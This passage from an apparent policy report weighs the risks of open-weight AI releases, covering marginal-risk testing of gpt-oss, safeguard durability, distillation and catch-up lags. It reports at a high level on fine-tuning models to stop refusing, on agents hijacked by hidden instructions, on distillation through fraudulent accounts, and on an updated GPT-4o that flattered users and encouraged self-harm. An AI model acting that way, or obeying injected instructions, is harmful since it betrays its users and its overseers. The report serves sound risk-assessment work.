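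They also find that greater openness attracts developers to weaker models but deters them from models scoring above about 0.43, perhaps because few people can run the largest ones. Companies in the sample were less open as their models approached the frontier. If that pattern holds generally, companies whose work would help rivals most are the least likely to publish it.

In Jamison and Yu's model, the quality of AI systems can change, but companies choose only how open to be, not how much to spend on research. Their data also exclude closed AI models. Neither paper can therefore test Taylor's prediction about how a closed company's research spending responds to a free rival.

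### The industry letter of July 2026

The political case for open weights reached a wide audience through a letter dated 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the software company Palantir. Companies kept signing, so news reports give different totals; PPC Land counted 77 three days later. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same date but more than 270 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is on neither list.

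The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They praised open weights for increasing rivalry among developers, which they said speeds up innovation. They did not claim that releases slow the race, and citing the letter as evidence for that misreads it. Their argument about competition and Taylor's could both be right if free models lower prices and spread AI widely while making the most expensive training runs less profitable.

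Ball wrote that the Trump administration's best move would be to create regulatory risk for companies using Chinese open models, though he later called this a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, replied that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition", and he named OpenAI and Anthropic, according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026).

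Their public positions don't go that far. OpenAI signed the letter within days. Amodei wrote on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But Sacks had some grounds for suspicion. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* recounts that about five weeks before his remarks, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier releases that fail independent tests. Large companies can afford such a system more easily than small ones.

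### What each side sells

The signatories have as much money at stake as the closed laboratories. Free models bring customers to Nvidia for chips, as Fortune (2026) points out, and to Microsoft and Amazon for rented computing power. Palantir's chief executive had spent July attacking closed laboratories' prices while his company worked with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for government agencies. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, many of which want cheap models to build on. Two days before the letter appeared, 179 startups wrote to the White House, presenting access to foreign open models as a matter of commercial survival.

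On the other side, *Cui Bono* observes that Anthropic's proposals on chips and distillation would protect its investment in training frontier models. OpenAI also makes most of its money from closed models, though it releases open ones too. The computer scientist Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. Nearly everyone with influence in this dispute stands to gain from a particular outcome, so knowing who gains does little to show which arguments are right.

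### Concentration and outside scrutiny

The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few companies. This argument has some support. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered a shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over worries about hacking. *Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that both models went offline worldwide for 18 days. Customers lost access because of a decision most of them had no say in. They could have kept using a model whose weights they had already downloaded, if they had the hardware to run it.

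Nobody can switch off a dangerous open model in this way either, so the weight the episode deserves depends on whether one worries more about someone misusing an off switch or about not having one. Open weights also spread control less widely than the letter suggests, because much of it goes to the companies that host the largest models and to whoever can afford the next training run.

Outside scrutiny is a stronger argument, because some research is impossible without the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Outsiders can change an open model and study the effects, but the developer of a closed model decides what they may see. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, safety knowledge limits how fast companies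 can advance without risking disaster. If outside research adds to that knowledge, a release could make a given pace safer even if no company slows down. The benefit is smaller when researchers find a flaw after thousands of people have downloaded the weights, because the developer can't fix those copies.

### Defenders' access

The signatories also argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face turned to GLM after closed models blocked its requests. This shows that a defender may need a model immediately and may have to show it material that looks like an attack. It doesn't show that the weights had to be public, because a closed developer could approve trusted defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them. However, the attacking agents came from OpenAI, so keeping a model's weights private did not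 prevent the attack.

In another example from R Street Institute, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding security flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported getting comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models together. R Street Institute concludes that restricting one model does not contain a capability. But the firms had the advantage of searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws, and they could do it only because other developers had published the older models. The example is good evidence that a restriction can come too late, but not that earlier releases made no difference.

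In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian (2026), argues that the power to revoke access is less useful than it sounds, because it covers only a laboratory's own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. That is true of someone who downloads a Chinese model, but a developer can cut off a criminal who uses its closed model through an ordinary account.

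Open access helps defenders only if they can use it as quickly as attackers can. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of finding it. In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei argues that biology may be different, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to build and distribute. He presents this as a worrying possibility that developers should test before release. If he is right, the success of open models in computer security is weak evidence that publishing a model with advanced biological skills would be safe.

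## The case for deciding release by release

If open models help defenders in computer security but might help attackers in biology, one rule for every release seems too blunt. Some people would therefore judge each model by how much its publication adds to existing dangers, rather than ban or allow all open-weight releases.

Amodei argued for deciding release by release in the post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has. It could train such a model in secret and give it only to its army, whether or not its other models are open. The other is that someone uses a published model for a cyberattack or biological attack,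 which a legitimate American business is unlikely to do.

Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for hacking, biology and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. He argues that whether openness adds risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. This partly answers the warning from critics such as Sacks, reported by Axios, that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. The exemption does less for a company like Moonshot, which can't offset a dangerous skill by monitoring everyone who runs its model. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

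The US government took a similar position two years earlier. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but did not rule them out later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, but the NTIA's definition of marginal risk is still useful.

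Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels also reject an all-or-nothing choice in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). They propose tiers of release that depend on how dangerous a model is and how well its developer has shown that it is safe. They would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled. The NTIA left developers free to publish until evidence of heightened risk appeared, so the two approaches give opposite answers when the evidence is unclear, which it often is. The NTIA admitted that proof of a danger might come only after a model with that capability had been released, which is a good argument for the more cautious default. But requiring proof of safety from everyone would be excessive. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and the smallest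 hardly need the same scrutiny as the largest.

### How to measure what a release adds

A marginal-risk test begins by specifying an attacker and the kind of harm they want to do. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and suggests describing attackers before testing begins by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A model that adds nothing to a state laboratory's capabilities might greatly help a wealthy group of amateurs.

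The tester then sets a baseline, which is what this attacker could do without the new release. Under the NTIA's definition, a risk counts as marginal only if it goes beyond what is possible with closed models, with search engines and other technology, or with weights already published. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because an open model may add nothing to what a closed model can do but a good deal to what an attacker can do unmonitored.

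Next, the tester puts the model into the worst form that the attacker could realistically give it. A model that politely refuses every dangerous request reveals little about what it could do after someone has retrained it. Finally, the tester compares this altered model with the baseline on the same tasks. In principle, the quantity of interest is:

added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

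Nobody can observe either term directly, so testers use scores on exams and simulated tasks instead.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, then made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

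They compared these versions with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by trickery. They also used an absolute standard, OpenAI's "High" level of biological capability, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level.

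OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the models with human experts on several biology tests, with mixed results.

| Test | Expert score | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) | All scored lower |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (the experts' most common answers) | All scored above 63%, none above 80% |
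| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All scored lower |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. On professional-level hacking challenges, it scored 3 points below o3, and no model completed a simulated network attack unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

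OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. While the tests were under way, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which turned out to be competitive in biology with even the altered gpt-oss. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore add less to what was already available, though gpt-oss was no less capable than before.

OpenAI did not give its rivals' models the same extra training, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. This probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do, which errs on the side of caution. The tests could also understate the risk, because the extra training used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and a later attacker can apply better methods to the same weights. OpenAI also judged its own release, although it asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang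 to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent.

Even OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on which model has more practical knowledge. Wallace and colleagues put the altered gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. The tests used slightly different versions of the model, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but the difference suggests that a gap of one or two points means little. A rule based on marginal risk may have to decide cases on gaps of about that size.

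The tests also did not cover the release's effect on other developers. OpenAI checked gpt-oss's skill at AI research and found it no better than that of its closed models, but it did not examine whether a competitor could learn from the weights or would cut its safety work in response. A release can pass a test for misuse and still narrow the gap between rival developers. Such tests might, however, serve in court as a record of the misuse the developer foresaw.

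### How long safeguards last

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have removed the safeguards from thousands of released models, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can at most hope to make retraining so laborious that few people bother.

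One promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, though results are mixed. OpenAI cut several sets of biological data roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without that cut. Other researchers have greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Removing a whole field of science seems to have a more lasting effect than removing a narrow topic or teaching a model to refuse. Removing a whole field helps little with hacking, however, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

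Some safeguards protect the person running the model, who therefore has no reason to remove them. For example, outsiders can sometimes hijack an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks on its own, by hiding instructions in what it reads. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on two closed American models. In the same evaluation, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Good safeguards on an open model can therefore prevent a lot of ordinary harm even if they don't stop a determined attacker. However, fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens its safeguards without the user noticing.

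### Six small steps

The main criticism of the marginal-risk test is that many small increases in risk add up to a large one. Suppose a model's danger could be scored from 0 to 100 and the most dangerous published model scores 40. Suppose also that a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 points to the highest score so far.

| Release | Score | Added to the previous highest | Added since the start |
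|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 65 | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 70 | 5 | 30 |

If a rule lets each release score up to 5 points above the models already released, six releases can add 30 points without breaking it. The sixth model passes only because five others came before it. If it had been released first, it would have exceeded the limit by 25 points. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss led DeepSeek by 3 to 5 points, which a rule like this would have allowed.

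It can be reasonable to judge each release against the models already available. When a model that scores 65 for danger is already on thousands of computers, withholding one that scores 70 prevents at most the last 5 points of danger. But a series of individually reasonable decisions can lead to a total level of danger that nobody would have agreed to at the start.

Equal increases in the score may also cause very unequal harm. If amateurs can complete an attack only with a model that scores above 62, the fifth release causes most of the harm, although it adds no more points than the first. Two models with the same score can also differ in how many people can use them. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single high-end chip, but few people have the hardware for Kimi K3. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the things their scores don't capture.

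Supporters of judging each release by its marginal risk have recognized the problem with this approach. The NTIA warned in 2024 that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, in case a series of small increases across releases makes open models dangerous.

### Ceilings, allowances and delays

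The simplest remedy is an absolute ceiling. With a limit of 60, the fifth release in the table fails, however little it adds. OpenAI used its "High" level in roughly this way for gpt-oss. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which publishes open models. They argue that warnings should come at a lower level of capability for open models, because the developer can't restrict access later. But they say nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open weights.

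A ceiling works only if someone can tell that a model is below it. Testers can show that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous, but if they fail, they may just not have tried hard enough. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If a company with full control over its own model can't be sure, a strict ceiling could block many harmless releases, while a lenient one could allow a dangerous release that can't be undone.

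A cumulative account would measure every release against a fixed date instead of the latest model. If the total allowance in the example were 15 points, publication would stop after the third release. This would prevent the slow climb, but the fourth developer would have to keep its model closed because the first three had used up the allowance. Someone would also have to keep the account and decide when better defences justify a larger allowance. Tse and colleagues include society's ability to withstand an attack in their risk assessment, which allows that a given level of capability could become safer over time.

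A third remedy is to publish weights only after closed models have had the same capabilities for a while. The NTIA recommended tracking how long open models take to catch up, since the abilities of the best closed models indicate what open ones will soon be able to do. Suppose the best closed model becomes one point more dangerous each month, and open weights follow six months later. Open models stay six points less dangerous than the best closed model, but they still become 30 points more dangerous over 30 months. The delay gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't limit how dangerous open models eventually become. Six months may be plenty of time to repair software but far too little to produce a vaccine.

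Staged release uses such a delay to learn about the model itself. The developer might first sell access, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem turns up. Casper and colleagues give an example of what this could catch. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Chinese developers usually publish weights soon after offering access, which leaves little time to discover such a flaw.

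Delay also lets the leader keep more of its lead, but the leader can't make others delay. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that the Manhattan Institute cites, the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

### What testers cannot yet measure

Judging each release separately requires measurements that the field doesn't have. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, covering training data, resistance to tampering, testing, staged release and tracing copies. Some of the gaps exist because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered out or how much computing power they used to do so, which leaves outsiders unable to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

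After a model is released, researchers find it hard to follow where copies go, what people do with them and what harm results. A developer may predict that its release will add very little risk and never find out whether it was right, so it can't improve its forecasts by comparing them with outcomes, as people do in most fields. Zhang's proposal to describe the attacker in advance would at least make different companies' tests easier to compare, but he too notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish.

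Developers also share no common standard for acting on the results. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their example is Meta, which published its most advanced models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Laws in California and the European Union now require disclosures about risk, but according to Zhang, governments have mostly demanded such transparency without prescribing particular technical measures.

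### Antitrust protection in exchange for weights

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, proposes that any laboratory accepting this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation.

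The think tank wants American models to replace Chinese ones as the usual choice for people who build on open weights. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. The think tank attributes this gap partly to American companies releasing models too irregularly for customers to plan around. The bargain could also ease the race a little, because a laboratory that can lawfully cooperate with its rivals on safety has less reason to assume that they will use any pause to overtake it.

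The published models would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to release, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property. The think tank admits that the range of models that meet all three conditions may be narrow. The first condition is difficult because each new American model would have to be better than anything already available. Zhang observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make a model useful also seem to make it dangerous. If Chinese developers answered each American release with a stronger one, the schedule could produce the same climb as the six releases in the table. The independent evaluators could prevent this only if they applied a fixed ceiling and were willing to let a laboratory miss its scheduled date.

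## How much released weights help other developers catch up

The race argument counts against open weights only if a published model gives rival developers something they could not easily get elsewhere. They can build a product on the weights, train smaller models on the model's answers, or copy the methods its developer describes. But even without an open release, they can train on closed models' answers, hire their rivals' staff, work out the methods themselves or buy more computing power.

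### Building on someone else's weights

The clearest documented case is Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, on 27 January 2026. By 20 March Anysphere had launched Composer 2, and there were reports that it had built the model on K2.5. In a reply quoted in Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Anysphere and described an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

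Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large dataset, mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in a close copy of Cursor's own software and the training strengthened whatever had led to good solutions. The table compares the original and finished models with two closed ones on Cursor's own test and two public tests, SWE-bench Multilingual for fixing software bugs and Terminal-Bench for command-line work.

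| Model | Cursor's test | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor measured all these scores except Opus 4.6's on Terminal-Bench, which it took from the public leaderboard. The improvement is largest on the test Cursor designed around its own engineers' work. On the bug-fixing test, Moonshot had used a different set-up and reported 73.0 for the unaltered K2.5, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Cursor's training clearly made the model better at Cursor's kind of work, but the table is weaker evidence that it made the model better at coding in general.

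Still, Cursor, which was not a frontier developer, came close to the best closed models in a valuable field within two months of the release. It did most of the computation itself. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Cursor's additional training used 85% of that model's computing budget, which would leave about 15% for the work Moonshot had already done.

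The weights were probably worth more to Cursor than 15% of a computing bill, because a company that trains from scratch also pays for the experiments that show it how. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments.

Cursor might have managed without K2.5. Z.ai published GLM-5 on 11 February, and in Cursor's tests it beat the unaltered K2.5 on all three measures, scoring 42.7, 66.9 and 59.6. GLM-5 was not a perfect substitute, because it came out two weeks after K2.5 and Cursor chose its starting model partly for how efficiently it ran. But if Moonshot had kept K2.5 closed, Cursor would probably have lost some time and quality rather than the whole product. It would have lost much more if nobody had published a large model.

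Cursor has since begun to move away from other companies' weights. The Decoder reports that it is training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceX and xAI, using ten times the computing power. When Cursor announced the partnership, it said a shortage of computing power had held back its training. Open weights gave a company far behind the frontier a strong product, and perhaps the revenue and experience to compete more seriously, but not the means to train a frontier model.

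A developer just behind the leaders would gain less from the same weights. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, a developer that could reuse everything in K2.5 would save less than a tenth of the computation needed for GPT-5. A developer that already had a better model would save almost nothing.

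### Training small models on a large model's answers

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published several smaller models distilled from R1. Some of these started as Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had released with open weights. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Epoch AI lists their results on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

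| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its ability to answer science questions. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would earn about 25%. MATH scores alone therefore overstate how much of a large model's ability a small one gains through distillation.

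People who wanted a capable model on modest hardware gained most from these releases. DeepSeek also gained, because it could start from Alibaba's weights instead of training each small model from scratch. None of the distilled models in the table matches R1, so distillation mainly spreads existing capability to developers below R1's level. It could still help a company overtake the developer of the original model later, if the company used the time and money it saved to develop something new.

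A developer can distil a closed model too, but having the weights makes it easier. In the strict sense, distillation trains a student model on the probability that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. For example, the teacher might assign 60% to "therefore" and 30% to "so". Its written answer contains only one of those words, but anyone with the weights can calculate both probabilities and train the student on them. They can also generate as many answers as their hardware allows.

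How much computing power distillation saves is uncertain. The research model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques. Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut the computing power needed to approach the frontier severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

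### Copying the methods

Composer 2 also shows how methods spread. The American product was built on one Chinese company's model, K2.5, and relied on engineering from another, DeepSeek. K2.5 uses DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a design that saves memory. Cursor trained Composer 2 with a variant of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, and moved data between chips with DeepSeek's DeepEP software.

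GRPO has a model attempt the same problem several times, then reinforces or discourages each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. The original version divides that difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures their spread. If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the last one gets about −1.7 after the division. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, a wrong answer gets only −1, so the original method can penalize a trivial flaw more than a mistake. Cursor left out the division for this reason. It also adopted a correction, published by other researchers, that removes a bias related to answer length.

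DeepSeek's rivals, including the leading closed laboratories, therefore got a method that outsiders had already helped to improve. Epoch AI points out that if a technique makes every developer twice as efficient, a company with ten times its rival's computing power keeps its tenfold advantage. Some innovations save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs, which would favour the leader.

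Most of this knowledge could also have spread through papers and code without the weights. The weights let outsiders check that a method works and build on the result, but a study that credits the weights with everything in the accompanying report will overstate their effect.

Newcomers seem to have benefited from DeepSeek's release of both weights and papers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote in November 2025 that some Chinese laboratories had started building foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. He added that many Chinese companies needed only six months to roughly match the best open models. They could use DeepSeek's weights, read its papers or take encouragement from its example, so their speed does not show which helped most.

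### What Anthropic accused its rivals of taking

Anthropic had kept Claude's weights private and did not sell access in China. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
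| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, computer use, vision, work as an agent |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records. None of the accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

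The amounts of data are large enough to matter in two of the three cases. Epoch AI uses Lambert's estimate of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 billion, far more than the 4 billion DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion, which might help train a model that grades answers but seems too little to explain DeepSeek's general progress.

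It is unclear how much the Chinese laboratories benefited from the data they allegedly took. Anthropic claims that their rapid advances "depend in significant part" on it, but the company has an interest in that conclusion because it supports strict export controls on chips. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the disputed data. Lambert thinks the amount of data MiniMax allegedly took could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he also notes that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

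This is one reason to be cautious about the Trump administration's similar accusation over Kimi K3 in July 2026, which Moonshot denied and several outside researchers found technically doubtful. Claude's answers could have improved a model that Moonshot had already trained, but they could hardly have replaced the original training of such a large model. The accounts Anthropic described in February are also not enough to establish what Moonshot did for a model it announced in July.

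The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says distillation might explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if closed models refused most hacking requests, giving a distiller few useful examples. But a shortage of computing power or a decision to train less on hacking could also explain it.

If Anthropic's accusation is true, it weakens the case that rivals catch up because of open weights. The three companies would have learned from a model whose weights had not been released, and which was stronger than most open models they could have downloaded. However, Anthropic could ban accounts and make the copying slower and more expensive.

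### Hiring, rediscovery and computing power

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral. Researchers also move to the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living. Hiring may therefore help the leading companies more than those trying to catch up.

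Rivals can also work out a method once they know it is possible. After Google DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the general outline of DeepMind's design built a similar system within seven months. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Similarly, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had published neither the weights nor the full method.

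Computing power is harder to copy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed methods, new hires and distillation together make up for a gap of that size, though it says its evidence is limited. Its analysis does not separately estimate the value of building on downloaded weights. But the Composer case also suggests that downloaded weights don't make up for a lack of computing power, because Cursor already had a strong free model when it turned to SpaceX for computing power.

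### How far behind the open models are

These influences are hard to separate, so people usually measure the result, which is how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on this index. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

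Government testers have concentrated on hacking. The British estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute's earlier estimate of 6 to 10 months covers models released between January and September 2025.

Several organisations have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. They include the British institute's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. The table shows how much the estimated lag of a single model depends on the test.

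| Source and test | Closed model at a similar level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

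More recent results are at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, published in September 2026. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its hacking index, trailed by six to seven months. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the figures do not prove that the gap has grown.

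A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

American and British testers examined K3 a few days before Moonshot released its weights. They published the results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking.

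One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had known weaknesses and no active defenders, so K3's one success suggests a threat to small, poorly protected companies but is weaker evidence of a threat to well-defended ones.

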